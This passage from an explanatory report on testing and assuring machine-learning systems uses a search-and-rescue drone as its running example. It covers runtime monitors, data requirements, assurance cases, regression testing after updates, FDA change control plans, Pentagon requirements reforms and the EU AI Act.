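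| Speed of descent | Takeover height, still air (*a* = 3 m/s²) | Takeover height, downdraught (*a* = 2 m/s²) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 m/s | 22.7 m | 24 m |
| 6 m/s | 27 m | 30 m |
| 8 m/s | 32.7 m | 38 m |

Engineers can inspect the few lines of code that do this calculation, prove them correct, and test them by commanding the drone to dive. If the monitor passes, the height limit holds even if the learned component is badly trained, provided that the assumptions about the drone and the air are right. If the engineers assume still air and the drone descends at 6 metres per second in a downdraught, it could sink to 12 metres. If they assume a downdraught, the monitor will interrupt some descents that would have been safe.

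This works for height because the drone can measure it and because climbing or hovering is usually safe. The monitor can't enforce "do not miss a person", since it would have to recognise people itself. Even the height limit is hard to enforce safely when a helicopter is overhead, because climbing is dangerous and hovering drains the battery. Similarly, a driverless car that stops in its lane on a motorway may be hit from behind. The hospital's assistant can safely refuse most questions it can't answer, but not one from a patient who has just taken an overdose. In such cases, the engineers have to specify a safe response for each situation, which the monitor was meant to make unnecessary.

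A monitor can also check the network's inputs. *Integrating High-Level Requirements to Low-Level Tests with Machine-Readable V&V Specifications* (Arief, Akarma and colleagues, 2026) describes a medical service that must not return a diagnosis when the picture quality is too poor. The engineers turn this into a requirement to reject pictures with a "blur metric" above 0.35, measured as the variance of the Laplacian. The service passes the test if it rejects every picture in a blurred set.

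This requirement is verifiable, but it has two faults. First, the variance of the Laplacian measures how sharply brightness changes between neighbouring pixels, so it is higher for sharp pictures. An engineer who followed the wording literally would reject sharp pictures and accept blurred ones, though the test would reveal that mistake. Second, a service that rejected every picture would pass the test, so the engineers also need to set a minimum share of clear pictures that the service must accept.

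### Requirements for the training data

The service can specify the contents of the training pictures more easily than the behaviour that results from them. It might require the pictures to include at least 200 people for every pair of levels of cover, light and clothing (*coverage*), the mix of people to match a stated table (*balance*), and no more than 1 per cent of the outlines to be wrong (*label quality*). A clerk can check the first two requirements with a spreadsheet.

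The service still has to decide what counts as a balanced set of pictures. Suppose 1 in 50 missing walkers is a child. If 10,000 pictures of people match the proportions in real searches, 200 show children. That is an average of about 22 for each of the nine combinations of cover and light, which may be too few for the network to learn from. If half the pictures show children, the network trains on more examples of them but fewer of adults, who are far more common in real searches.

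The service needs to have a second labeller check a sample of the pictures, especially for people the first labeller missed. If the two search the same pictures separately, the service can estimate how many people are in them with a method ecologists use to estimate animal populations. If one labeller finds 90 people, the other finds 80, and 72 appear on both lists, the estimated total is 90 × 80 ÷ 72 = 100. Together they found 98 different people, so they probably both missed about two. This assumes that the labellers miss people independently. Someone well hidden in heather is hard for both to see, so the true number missed is probably higher.

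Data that meet all these requirements still don't determine what the network learns, as shown by the differences between McCoy, Min and Linzen's 100 copies of a language model. The requirements also cover only the conditions somebody thought to include. In the verification contest, a network trained on German road signs was right on 96 per cent of German test pictures, 88 per cent of Belgian ones and 82 per cent of Chinese ones, even though its designers had removed the signs that Germany doesn't use. Checking the German data would not have revealed the drop.

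### Requirements for the developer's work

Some failure rates are too low to measure by testing, so aviation regulators have long specified how engineers must develop software. For example, engineers trace each piece of code to a requirement and test it against that requirement. This doesn't work for machine learning because a trained parameter doesn't correspond to any requirement, so standards bodies have written new process requirements for it.

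AMLAS, which stands for Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems, is a method that the University of York published in 2021. It divides the work into six stages:

1. Define the component's role in the system and its safety.
2. Write safety requirements for the component.
3. Specify, collect and check the data.
4. Train the model.
5. Verify the model with data that the developers didn't use in training.
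6. Install the model in the system and test it there.

At each stage of AMLAS, the developer produces evidence and explains why it is sufficient, and returns to an earlier stage if it isn't. The designers of SMIRK, an experimental emergency-braking system, followed AMLAS and published the result. AMLAS is free, voluntary guidance, and following it isn't enough to obtain a licence.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) calls its approach *learning assurance*. Its March 2024 concept paper, which is guidance, not law, covers systems that assist people or work in teams with them. It sets objectives for managing data and training, and for checking that the model still behaves as expected after engineers convert it to run on the aircraft's computer. In November 2025, EASA proposed more formal specifications for trustworthy AI, and the public consultation ran into February 2026.

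For road vehicles, the main document is ISO/PAS 8800, which ISO published in December 2024. It adapts two existing standards to AI, one on faults and the other on hazards that arise when nothing is broken, such as a camera that can't see through glare. It is a publicly available specification (PAS), a provisional document that ISO reviews after three years, so a full standard may differ. Arief and colleagues list ISO/PAS 8800 among the documents that require a traceable argument, supported by evidence, that an AI system is safe.

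An inspector checks a process requirement by looking at records and interviewing staff. A pass is evidence that the developer did the work, but good records don't guarantee a good network. The gap between the records and the network's quality is largest when a process requirement stands in for a quality that nobody can measure. *Verifying Machine Learning Interpretability Requirements through Provenance* (Vonderhaar, Couder and colleagues, 2026) replaces the requirement that people must be able to interpret a model with easily checked requirements to save the training data, the test data, the preparation steps and the resulting model.

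They tested the idea on a model that fits a straight line to data. They used the saved records to reproduce the line in a spreadsheet, which is good evidence that a person can follow how this model works. They acknowledge that people can't reproduce more complicated models this way and need other methods to explain them. The drone's developer could save every training picture and still not know why the network marked a particular rock.

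### Joining the evidence in an assurance case

None of these requirements shows by itself that the drone is ready for use, so the service makes an *assurance case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptable for a stated use. The service starts with a claim, such as "The drone is acceptable for daytime searches with a trained operator", and divides it into smaller claims until it can support each with evidence.

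| Smaller claim | Evidence | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Marks don't vanish after tiny changes in the picture | Proofs for 500 pictures | Whether the marks are right; all other pictures |
| The drone stays 15 m above the ground | Proof of the monitor's code; dive tests | Stronger downdraughts than the engineers assumed |
| The training pictures cover the planned conditions | Counts and a check of the labels | Conditions that nobody listed |
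| The delivered network is the one the developer tested | Process records | Whether that network is good enough |
| The drone finds people about as often as rescuers do | Searches for hidden volunteers | Conditions that nobody flew in |

The last row is essential because the other four could all be true of a drone that rarely finds anyone. The searches are weak evidence about rare failures such as flying into a tree, and the monitor provides a better argument about those.

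Software can keep the links in such a case up to date. Arief and colleagues built a tool that connects each requirement to its tests and draws the argument as a diagram. By default, it marks a requirement as inconclusive if any of its evidence is inconclusive and none has failed, so a missing test doesn't count as a pass. They evaluated the tool on its own code, with 36 requirements and 449 tests, so they have not yet shown how well it works for a product like the drone. The tool can detect a missing link, but a person still has to judge whether the evidence supports the claim.

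Critics argue that people who set out to show that a system is safe will find reasons to believe it. In 2006, a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people on board died. The official review, by Charles Haddon-Cave, concluded that the aircraft's safety case was full of errors and that the people who prepared it had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has argued that this bias is built into the method and that analysts should instead try to show that the system is *unsafe*.

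Defenders reply that engineers can be just as biased without an assurance case, and that a written argument at least gives outsiders something to challenge. Haddon-Cave wanted to keep such cases but make them shorter and call them "risk cases". Some engineers now add *defeaters*, specific reasons why a claim in the argument might be false, and must answer each one or admit that it remains open. For the drone, "the training pictures contain no foil blankets" would be a defeater for the claim about coverage.

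This answers the criticism only if someone has the knowledge and the motive to look for defeaters. A developer who writes them alone will tend to choose ones that are easy to answer. The service could pay an outside team to find them and give that team time with the drone on the hillside.

### Requirements drafted by a language model

All this requires a lot of writing, and language models can draft it in seconds. In *Towards an Agentic LLM-based Approach to Requirement Formalization from Unstructured Specifications*, Tagliaferro, Guindani and colleagues (2026) tested one, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, in April. They gave it descriptions of three robot tasks, such as delivering coffee, for which they had written 71 reference requirements by hand. The model had to extract requirements from the descriptions, filter out those that their verification program couldn't check, and translate the rest into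 formal queries for that program.

| Task | Result |
|---|---|
| Extract the requirements | Recovered 43 of 71 (60.6%), missed 28 |
| Filter out unverifiable ones | Caught 14 of 19 |
| Keep verifiable ones | Kept 49 of 52, wrongly rejected 3 |
| Translate into formal queries | 56 of 72 judged correct (77.8%) |

The missed requirements included conditions that prevent endless loops, guarantees that a task finishes, and ways to detect failure. For one robot, the model left out battery charge and human fatigue. It also added plausible rules that weren't in the description, such as a safe following distance. A reviewer who strikes out the invented rules may still not notice that a necessary one is missing.

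The filter classified 88.7 per cent of the 71 requirements correctly, but accepting every requirement would have been correct for 73.2 per cent. "Verifiable" also has a narrower meaning here than it does for the rescue service, because it depends on what one simulated model of the robot can represent. The filter rejects a requirement about physical damage if the simulation doesn't include damage, even if a tester could check the requirement on a real robot.

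Tagliaferro and colleagues tested each task separately and gave the model the correct input for the later ones, so they didn't measure how many requirements would be handled correctly in all three. If the success rates of 60.6, 94.2 and 77.8 per cent can be multiplied, about 44 per cent of the verifiable requirements would end up as correct queries. The separate figures also depend partly on a language model's judgement. It decided which extracted requirements matched the reference list, and it had to approve 31 of the 56 correct translations because their wording differed from the reference. In the third task, it approved all 25 translations that it judged.

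## What happens to a requirement when the system or its surroundings change?

Suppose the drone passes its tests in May and the rescue service starts using it. By January, the developer has delivered a retrained network, snow covers the hillsides, and the operators have stopped watching unmarked video. The service has to work out which earlier choices still hold and which tests it must repeat.

Engineers can usually test a conventional machine in order, from its parts to realistic trials, without returning to earlier stages. *Towards Multi-Fidelity Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Based Systems* (2024) explains that this does not work with machine learning, partly because a model's behaviour changes when developers update its training data.

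### Five kinds of change

| Change | Outcome | Factors | Threshold | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer retrains the network | Holds | Usually hold | Holds | Stale for the new version |
| A supplier updates a model without notice | Holds | Usually hold | Holds | Stale, but nobody knows since when |
| The inputs shift, for example to snow | Holds | Need new levels | Depends on how it is worded | Stale for the new conditions |
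| Users adapt | May be stale | Need new ones, such as experience with the drone | May be stale | Stale |
| The service finds a new purpose | Stale | Stale | Stale | Mostly stale |

Retraining doesn't change the requirement, because a search needs the same things whichever network is used. A system that learns in use effectively retrains itself between tests. The Department of Defense gives the example of a vehicle that gets stuck on fallen branches and then learns to avoid all brown surfaces. A system that keeps learning from common situations can also forget how to handle rare ones.

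The hospital's assistant could change without notice if it runs on a language model that another company hosts. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4. The share of programming answers that ran without editing fell from 52 to 10 per cent, largely because the June version put formatting marks around the code. The code itself may have been no worse, but most answers would have failed for a customer whose software ran them directly. The hospital can reduce this risk by paying for a fixed, dated version and by asking the same test questions every night.

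The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023), a study for the US Department of the Air Force, says that models in use are certain to meet conditions missing from their training data. When the inputs change, whether a model still meets its threshold depends on the threshold's wording. About 9 per cent of the drone's flags were real when 1 frame in 1,000 contained a person. If the service starts searching emptier country, where the figure is 1 in 10,000, under 1 per cent of the flags will be real, although the network hasn't changed. The network would now fail a threshold for the share of real flags that it passed before. It would still pass a threshold for false flags per hour, but the operator would see far fewer real people among the flags.

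Users can make an outcome uninformative by changing their habits. Suppose the service tracks the share of marks that operators confirm. If operators grow to trust the drone and confirm every mark without looking, that share rises to 100 per cent and no longer measures anything about the network.

A new purpose, such as finding people buried in an avalanche, requires new choices of outcomes, test factors and requirements. Military crews often find new uses for equipment. The Department of Defense describes how they worked out how to hit moving vehicles with the GBU-12, a laser-guided bomb designed for fixed targets such as buildings. An autonomous system has no continuous operator to make such adjustments, so testers have to show whether it can do a new job.

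### Updates that break what used to work

Training adjusts parameters that the network uses for many different pictures, so a change that helps with snow can also affect what it does in bracken. The average hides this because

new accuracy = old accuracy + share of cases fixed − share of cases broken

Suppose the service runs the old and new networks on the same 1,000 recorded clips, each showing a person:

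| | New version right | New version wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 880 | 20 | 900 |
| Old version wrong | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Total | 930 | 70 | 1,000 |

The update raises accuracy from 90 to 93 per cent, but the new version fails on 20 clips that the old version got right. If 15 of those are among the 60 clips in which the old version found someone under a bush, the new version fails on a quarter of those 60. Operators who learned from experience that the drone was good at finding people under bushes would now be wrong to rely on it for that.

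Chen, Zaharia and Zou measured a similar effect on 467 visual puzzles. GPT-4's score rose from about 25 per cent in March to 27 per cent in June, yet the June version got some puzzles wrong that the March version had solved. A few of these new errors may be due to chance, since a language model can answer the same question differently when asked twice.

The National Academies therefore want evaluators to test a retrained model under both the previous conditions and the newly observed ones. The service could write this as a *regression requirement*, which limits how much an update may break:

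1. On new searches, the updated drone shall meet the original requirement.
2. Of the 2,000 held-back clips that the current version gets right, the new version shall get at least 99 per cent right overall, and at least 97 per cent right at each level of cover and light.
3. The new version shall get all 60 clips on a list of critical cases right.

The rescuers choose the critical cases, which might include a child at dusk. The service has to withhold the clips from the developer, who could otherwise train the network on them. It should also add new clips after each failure in use.

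The hospital needs an extra step because its assistant's answers vary. An assistant that answers a question correctly 90 per cent of the time has a 59 per cent chance of getting it right five times in a row, but even unchanged, it will still get it wrong one time in ten after that. The evaluator should therefore rerun the old version on the regression questions and count only failures in excess of the old version's against the new one.

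A strict regression requirement can also block a good update. The updated version in the table finds 30 more people per 1,000 overall, so the service may accept the losses under bushes, or it may ask the developer to fix them first. To make that choice, it must compare the versions clip by clip.

### Agreeing in advance which changes need new tests

Repeating every test after every update would be too expensive, and the Department of Defense accepts that someone has to judge which revised models need revalidation. A regulator can settle part of that question before the changes happen.

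In the United States, the maker of a medical device normally needs new clearance from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Since December 2022, the law has let makers submit a *predetermined change control plan* instead. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan for Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, final since December 2024 and reissued in August 2025, asks for three parts. For an invented program that looks for pneumonia in chest X-rays, they might contain this:

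| Part | Question it answers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Description of modifications | What will change? | Retraining so that the program works with two more models of scanner |
| Modification protocol | How will the maker collect data, retrain, test and release the update? | New X-rays from five hospitals; no loss of more than 1 percentage point in cases found on the old scanners |
| Impact assessment | What are the benefits and risks, alone and together? | More patients served; a risk of more misses on old scanners, which the test in the protocol limits |

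The FDA reviews the plan with the device. If it authorises both, the maker can release an update without another submission, as long as the update follows the plan and passes the plan's tests. The maker must not release an update that fails. The plan can't cover a new intended use, such as looking for tumours.

As with the drone's non-inferiority margin, small permitted losses can add up over several updates, so the protocol should compare each update with the version that the FDA reviewed. To prevent a related drift between products, Congress requires a maker claiming that its new device is equivalent to an older one to compare the new device with the older one as the FDA authorised it, before any planned changes.

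The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), known as Directive 3000.09, bases retesting on the effects of a change rather than a list of permitted changes. After the first operational tests, any further change must undergo "appropriate" checks that critical safety features have not degraded. Testers must look for new *operating states*, or modes, and test each new or revised state at the direction of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E). If the change affects the state transition matrix, which is the table of states and the moves between them, the whole system may need another operational test. The military service that owns the weapon must also watch for changes in its surroundings that call for more testing.

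The directive doesn't cover a rescue drone, but the Department of Defense recommends its principles for all autonomous systems. Adding a mode in which the drone descends for a closer look would create a new state and new moves between states, so it could trigger a full retest. Retraining the network would leave the table of states unchanged, even if the drone could no longer recognise children. The general rule on safety features would still apply, but somebody would have to decide that recognising children is a safety feature.

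These rules may change soon. A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update of the directive within 90 days and yearly reviews after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. Its stated aim is to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", as quoted by the Office of Senator Ruben Gallego. A week after the memorandum, Gallego (2026) wrote to the Secretary of Defense to ask how he would limit the risks if the revision shortened testing. The update was still pending in July, when Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* suggested tightening the directive's definitions.

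Developers can also reduce retesting through design. The Department of Defense recommends *code isolation*, which separates critical software from the rest so that changes to noncritical parts need only small tests. Those changes must also not disrupt users' critical tasks. A new colour scheme for the drone's map can't affect the flight software, but it could make the marks harder to see.

### Monitoring when the right answer comes late or never

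Many severe failures are too rare to appear in tests before delivery, so the Department of Defense recommends continuing to test systems once they are in use, and monitoring them through logs, telemetry and user reports. This monitoring tracks performance over weeks and months, whereas a runtime monitor overrides the drone during a flight. Logs record what the drone did, but the service often doesn't know what the drone should have done.

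The service may not learn that the drone missed someone until months after the search. A foot team may find a walker in March in a gully that the drone searched in December. Suppose the drone misses ten people every month, and half of those misses come to light within three months. By the end of December, the service might have recorded five misses for September and only one for December, so the drone would seem to be improving. The service can avoid this mistake by allowing the same amount of time for misses to come to light after each search, for example by comparing months only once 90 days have passed and counting only the misses found within that time. It also has to keep the flight path, the video and the version number for each search until that time is up.

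In other cases, the service never learns whether the drone was right and has to rely on indirect signs. It can track the inputs, such as the share of frames with snow, and the outputs, such as flags per hour. A sudden change is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't show that the drone has become worse, since flags per hour also rise when more walkers are out. The drone can also get worse without any change in these measures, if the extra false flags it raises equal the extra real people it misses.

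Disagreement between the machine and a person is a more direct sign. The National Academies describe self-driving systems that save the data from moments when the software and the driver disagree. The drone's operators disagree with it when they reject a mark. These rejections reveal false marks but not missed people, because nobody studies the unmarked video. Checking a random sample of that video would be slow, since only 5 of the 98,906 unflagged frames in the earlier example contained a person. At ten seconds a frame, a reviewer would need about 55 hours to find each one.

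The service could instead hide a volunteer once a week without telling the operator. These searches would reveal a collapse in the success rate within weeks but might miss a slow decline, because even with a full year of 52 searches, a success rate of 90 per cent has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points either way. The service should decide beforehand what result would make it ground the drone or repeat the full test.

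All of this depends on equipment that records the right data. The National Academies point out that aircraft will need to capture sensor data in a form suitable for retraining and send it back, and that the military has to include this in the aircraft's requirements. A drone that overwrites its video after each flight can't support any of these checks except the one that uses hidden volunteers.

### Changing a threshold during development

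A threshold can also change because developers learn more about the system. Department of Defense requirements often pair the threshold with a more ambitious value, the *objective*. The department expects that fuller measurements of AI systems will allow trades, so that a system that misses one threshold but exceeds an objective on another measure can still be acceptable if the mission succeeds.

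Suppose the threshold for the drone is to flag 90 per cent of people on one pass, and it flags only 84 per cent. But it flies much faster than its objective, so it can search each gully twice in the time allowed. Two passes will flag 97 per cent of people if the misses are independent, but still only 84 per cent if the drone misses the same people both times. Accepting the lower detection rate in exchange for the speed might be sensible, because the original 90 per cent was a guess about what a successful search would need. The service can't tell whether it is from the separate scores for detection and speed, so it has to test two-pass searches with hidden volunteers.

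The objection is that this lets people define a failure away. After a disappointing test, a developer can almost always find something that the system does better than planned, and "the mission still succeeds" is easy to claim if nobody said beforehand what success meant. The service can answer this by fixing the outcome for the whole search and its threshold before testing, and by allowing trades only among the component thresholds below it. It should also keep a record of each change:

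| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Original threshold and its reason | 90% flagged on one pass; estimated from foot searches |
| What was known at the time of the change | 84% flagged in 400 trials |
| New threshold | 80% on one pass, with two passes required |
| Evidence that the mission still succeeds | New searches, flown after the change, against the unchanged limit on time to a find |
| Result against both thresholds | Fails the original; passes the new one |
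| Date and approval | Entered before the new searches |

The second row matters most because it shows later readers that the service lowered the threshold after seeing the result. The Department of Defense recommends documenting the tolerance for risk and the acceptable range of behaviour before deployment, but a team could do that after the last test and set both to fit the results.

### When every system passes

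An outcome can also stop being useful because systems improve. A benchmark is *saturated* when scores are too close to the maximum to separate the best systems. In ARC Prize's results for GPT-6 Astra, the scores with the Provider Adapter were between 96.7 and 99.9 per cent at all six levels of reasoning effort, so an evaluator can learn little from them about which level works best. With the Standard harness, scores on the same benchmark ranged from 17.5 to 62.7 per cent.

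Chance also matters more when scores are near the maximum. Suppose one system solves 99 per cent of problems of a certain kind and another solves 97 per cent, so the weaker one fails three times as often. On a test of 50 such problems, if the systems' errors are independent, the better system will score higher only 62 per cent of the time. They will tie 26 per cent of the time, and the weaker one will score higher 12 per cent of the time.

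A requirement still applies after its test is saturated. If every drone on the market finds 99 per cent of people in the open at noon, the service still needs a drone that can do so, but it can no longer use that result to choose between suppliers. It can test harder levels, such as people under bushes at dusk, or measure another outcome, such as the time taken to find someone. It should also run a few older drones on the new test to relate the new scores to the old ones. The easy clips are still useful for checking updates, because a new version that starts to fail them has almost certainly broken something.

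## Who should set the outcomes, the factors and the requirements?

In the drone example, the rescue service has made nearly all the choices so far. These choices involve four decisions: how much risk is acceptable, which outcomes represent success, which factors to include in the test, and who judges the result. Six groups have a claim to take part in them.

| Group | What they know | What they want | Whom they answer to |
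|---|---|---|---|
| Operators | How searches go wrong, and what tires them | A drone that makes the work easier | Their chief |
| Buyer (the rescue service) | Its budget and its past searches | A useful drone, soon | Its funders and the public |
| Developer | The training data, the design and early failures | A sale | Its owners |
| Independent testers | How to plan a test and read the results | A sound report, and more work | Whoever pays for the test |
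| Regulator | Accidents across many operators | No accident that it could have prevented | The government and the courts |
| Affected people (walkers, families, residents) | What they wear, do and fear | Rescue, safety and privacy | Nobody |

### Accepting a risk on other people's behalf

Suppose the developer can make the network more or less sensitive. At the higher setting, the drone overlooks 4 of every 100 missing people and sends foot teams on 60 needless night walks. At the lower setting, it overlooks 10 people and causes 15 needless walks. The higher setting therefore finds 6 more people but causes 45 more needless walks, or 7.5 for each extra person found. A missing person's family would gladly accept those extra walks, but a team leader who has seen a colleague fall in the dark might not.

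Testers can measure the 7.5, but that doesn't give them the authority to decide whether the trade-off is acceptable. The head of the rescue service is well placed to decide, being responsible for both the missing people and the foot teams. The developer should advise on what is achievable, because if no drone can meet the threshold, the service won't get a drone. But the developer shouldn't choose the setting, because it doesn't bear the consequences for either group.

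The head of the service shouldn't accept every risk either. A drone that flies lower may find more people, but it is also more likely to hit somebody on a footpath. The service and the developer both gain from flying low, while the people on the path have no say in it. An aviation regulator can protect them with a height limit that the service can't waive.

### Choosing outcomes and listing factors

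Operators and buyers usually know best what a successful search looks like, but they can overlook harm to other people. For example, residents may object to a drone filming their gardens, but nobody will count the hours of such video unless someone asks. The developer can explain what the drone's logs can record. The developer shouldn't make the final choice of outcome, though, because the easiest outcome for it to improve is the score on its own labelled pictures.

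The service could let anyone add to the list of candidate factors, including a walking club whose members carry foil blankets, and require a written reason before anyone removes one. Testing a factor that turns out not to matter wastes a few flights, but missing one that does can spoil the whole test. The testers will eventually have to shorten the list to fit the budget. If the developer alone chose what to cut, it could remove the conditions it is most worried about.

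### Independence and inside knowledge

A developer that designs its own test can make the test easy without faking anything. In the earlier trial with forty volunteers, the drone found everyone who stood and 70 per cent of those who lay down. By choosing how many volunteers lie down, the developer could get any score from 70 to 100 per cent with the same drone, and could defend each choice as typical of some real search.

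Buyers can have the same motive once they have committed to a product. The Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2025) traces the Pentagon's operational test office to concerns that the military services were testing weapons inadequately and that Congress wasn't getting the information it needed to oversee them. This account comes from a critic of recent cuts to the office.

However, outsiders can miss factors that only the builder knows about. For example, OpenAI nearly tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on ARC-AGI-3 by changing two settings in the harness. A tester who didn't know how the model was meant to run could easily have attributed the low score to a lack of ability.

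OpenAI's finding became more credible once ARC Prize had also measured a large effect. The drone's developer could play a similar role by proposing factors and explaining the correct settings. Someone else should then choose the test cases, keep them secret from the developer, run them, and report all the results.

Independence also depends on who pays. A laboratory that the developer hires may worry about its next contract, so the service should pay for the test. Even an independent tester can't find much without enough time, staff and access to the system.

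### How the Pentagon writes requirements

For 22 years, major US weapons went through the Joint Capabilities Integration and Development System (JCIDS). According to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Ends JCIDS in Major Requirements Reform*, JCIDS was the formal process for defining requirements and setting the criteria for evaluating future programmes. A council of the services' second-in-command officers, led by the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, reviewed and validated the requirements.

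The Department of Defense wrote its February 2025 guidebook on AI-enabled systems with this process in mind. The JCIDS manual listed four performance requirements that programmes had to address: protecting personnel, surviving attack, staying ready for use, and managing energy. The department expects AI to make little difference to most of them, except that it creates new openings for cyberattack and that models in service must be monitored and retested. It expects most of the difficulty to come from requirements specific to each system, such as what a sensor must detect.

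Testers used to check mainly that a requirement was testable. Under the guidebook, they should also check that a practical, affordable series of tests could show whether the system meets it. They should also advise on contracts, on how crews will use the system, and on the design, since one design may need far more testing than another.

This wider role can give testers more power than anyone intended. US policy requires autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and the guidebook says someone must turn this into a testable hypothesis. Suppose a tester writes that a tired operator shall be able to cancel a wrong target within five seconds in 19 out of 20 trials. The tester has then decided part of what "appropriate" means. A commander who answers for the use of force should approve those numbers before they go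 into a test plan.

### The end of the joint process

In August 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and his deputy, Steve Feinberg, ordered the closure of JCIDS. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Hegseth Cuts JCIDS in Move to Speed Weapons Development* dates the memorandum to 20 August. A copy under the department's newer name, Department of War's *Reforming the Joint Requirements Process to Accelerate Fielding of Warfighting Capabilities* (2025), bears the date 7 November. It divides the old work among several bodies:

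- Each military service decides its own requirements. The Joint Staff validates only those that the law says it must, within 15 days and with a single round of comments.
- The council of senior officers draws up a yearly ranking of "Key Operational Problems", the joint force's most pressing needs.
- A new board matches money to the top problems, with a reserve fund to draw on.
- A new engineering group works with companies on those problems and runs experiments to refine what the military should ask for.

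The Pentagon put the detailed replacement in place in January 2026 (Bertuca, 2026, *Pentagon begins sweeping overhaul of joint requirements process*). The services are still writing their own rules. The U.S. Air Force's *Interim Air Force Guidance for Requirements Process* (2026), for instance, applies only until permanent documents are ready.

Experimenting before fixing a requirement suits learned systems, because nobody knows what a network can do before training it. The memorandum also tells the services to give acquisition staff more freedom to trade performance for faster delivery or lower cost. That can be sensible, but the service that wants the weapon now writes the requirement, may relax it, and has fewer outsiders to convince. The memorandum doesn't mention the operational test office.

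That office had already shrunk. In the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), dated 27 May, Hegseth wrote that an internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that slowed the delivery of weapons. He ordered the office cut from 94 people to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader, according to Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025).

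GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), a review by the audit office of Congress, shows that the cut went deep but that the office later regained some posts:

| Authorised civilian posts | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 |
| Air | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Space and strategic | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Land and expeditionary | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Cyber | 10 | 5 | 9 |
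| Unassigned | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 89 | 30 | 45 |

The office also cut the list of programmes it oversees from 265 in 2024 to 173 in 2025. Even so, each authorised post now covers about four programmes instead of three. GAO says several factors led to the shorter list, so the staff cuts may not explain the whole reduction.

These figures measure the amount of oversight, not whether any weapon is now worse. Hegseth's supporters can argue that the old office duplicated work the services already did. GAO asks whether Congress should explicitly require the office to oversee classified programmes and those on a faster acquisition track.

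### Access to the training data

Independent testers of a learned system need more than the finished product. The Department of Defense says that the contract determines what they can see, so they should state early which data they need and what it will cost to test without them. It recommends considering four kinds of information:

- the training data and their labels, including any artificial examples;
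- the model's results during development, which help to predict how it will behave in untested conditions and after updates;
- the developer's procedures, such as how it kept the test data separate from the training data;
- readings from inside the system that help to show whether it made a good decision for a good reason.

We can estimate how useful the training data is to the drone's testers. Suppose the drone has one fault, which makes it fail in half of its searches under one of 27 combinations of cover, light and height, and it never fails under the others. The testers can make 54 flights. If they know nothing about the training pictures, they fly each combination twice and have a 75 per cent chance of seeing the drone fail.

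Now suppose the developer shares the pictures, and three of the combinations turn out to be rare in them. The testers fly those three ten times each and the other 24 once. If the fault lies in one of the three, they have a 99.9 per cent chance of seeing it. Without the pictures, they would need 270 flights, ten for each of the 27 combinations, to get the same chance. But if the fault lies elsewhere, their chance drops from 75 to 50 per cent. Under this plan, knowing which combinations are rare helps only if the fault is more likely than not to be in one of them.

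The department argues for access but doesn't measure how much it improves tests. The chest X-ray study by Zech and colleagues, described earlier, gives the argument some support. Anyone with the training data could have seen that pneumonia was far more common in one hospital system's X-rays and suspected that the network might learn to recognise the hospital, although this is easier to see in hindsight.

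Developers have reasons not to share their data, which may have cost more to collect than the network cost to train, and which a rival could learn from. The department suggests asking for bids with different levels of sharing. If each flight costs the rescue service £500, the 216 flights it might avoid would cost £108,000, so it could reasonably pay a little more for a drone that comes with its training pictures.

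Testers also need somewhere to keep what they learn. The Institute for Defense Analyses, a contractor, manages the data store that the operational test office relies on. GAO asks whether the department needs its own.

There is less evidence on the value of including users. The department suggests that contracts could require the government to supply typical users for tests, because people vary widely in how they respond to AI, with some trusting it too much and others too little. This is a good reason to test the drone with ordinary operators instead of the developer's pilots, but it doesn't show how much a test improves when users or affected people also help choose the outcomes.

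### What the EU's AI Act leaves to the provider

The EU's AI Act puts more of these decisions into law. It imposes duties for *high-risk* systems, which include programs that mark exams or rank emergency calls. Most of these duties fall on the *provider*, the organisation that develops or commissions the system and sells it or puts it into use under its own name.

The European Commission's *Article 9* gives the Act's rules on risk management. The provider must test the system before it goes on the market, and earlier where appropriate. Testing must show that the system works consistently for its intended purpose and meets the Act's requirements. It must use "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds that are appropriate to the intended purpose". The provider may test in real-world conditions, under a separate article.

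The words "prior defined" prevent a provider from choosing a measure after seeing the results. The word "probabilistic" allows for the fact that a learned system will sometimes fail. But Article 9 doesn't specify a metric, a number, a list of factors or an acceptable level of remaining risk, so the provider has to set all four.

Take an invented program that ranks emergency calls. Its provider decides in advance that it must recognise at least 93 per cent of urgent calls, with 95 per cent confidence. It tests 1,000 urgent calls:

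| Caller's language | Urgent calls | Recognised | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| The national language | 900 | 873 | 97% |
| Other languages | 100 | 77 | 77% |
| All | 1,000 | 950 | 95% |

The program passes because the lower confidence limit for all calls is 93.9 per cent, but it misses almost a quarter of urgent calls in other languages. People who speak those languages would probably have asked for a separate threshold. A regulator might later decide that the provider's threshold was not "appropriate to the intended purpose", but somebody would first have to separate the results by language.

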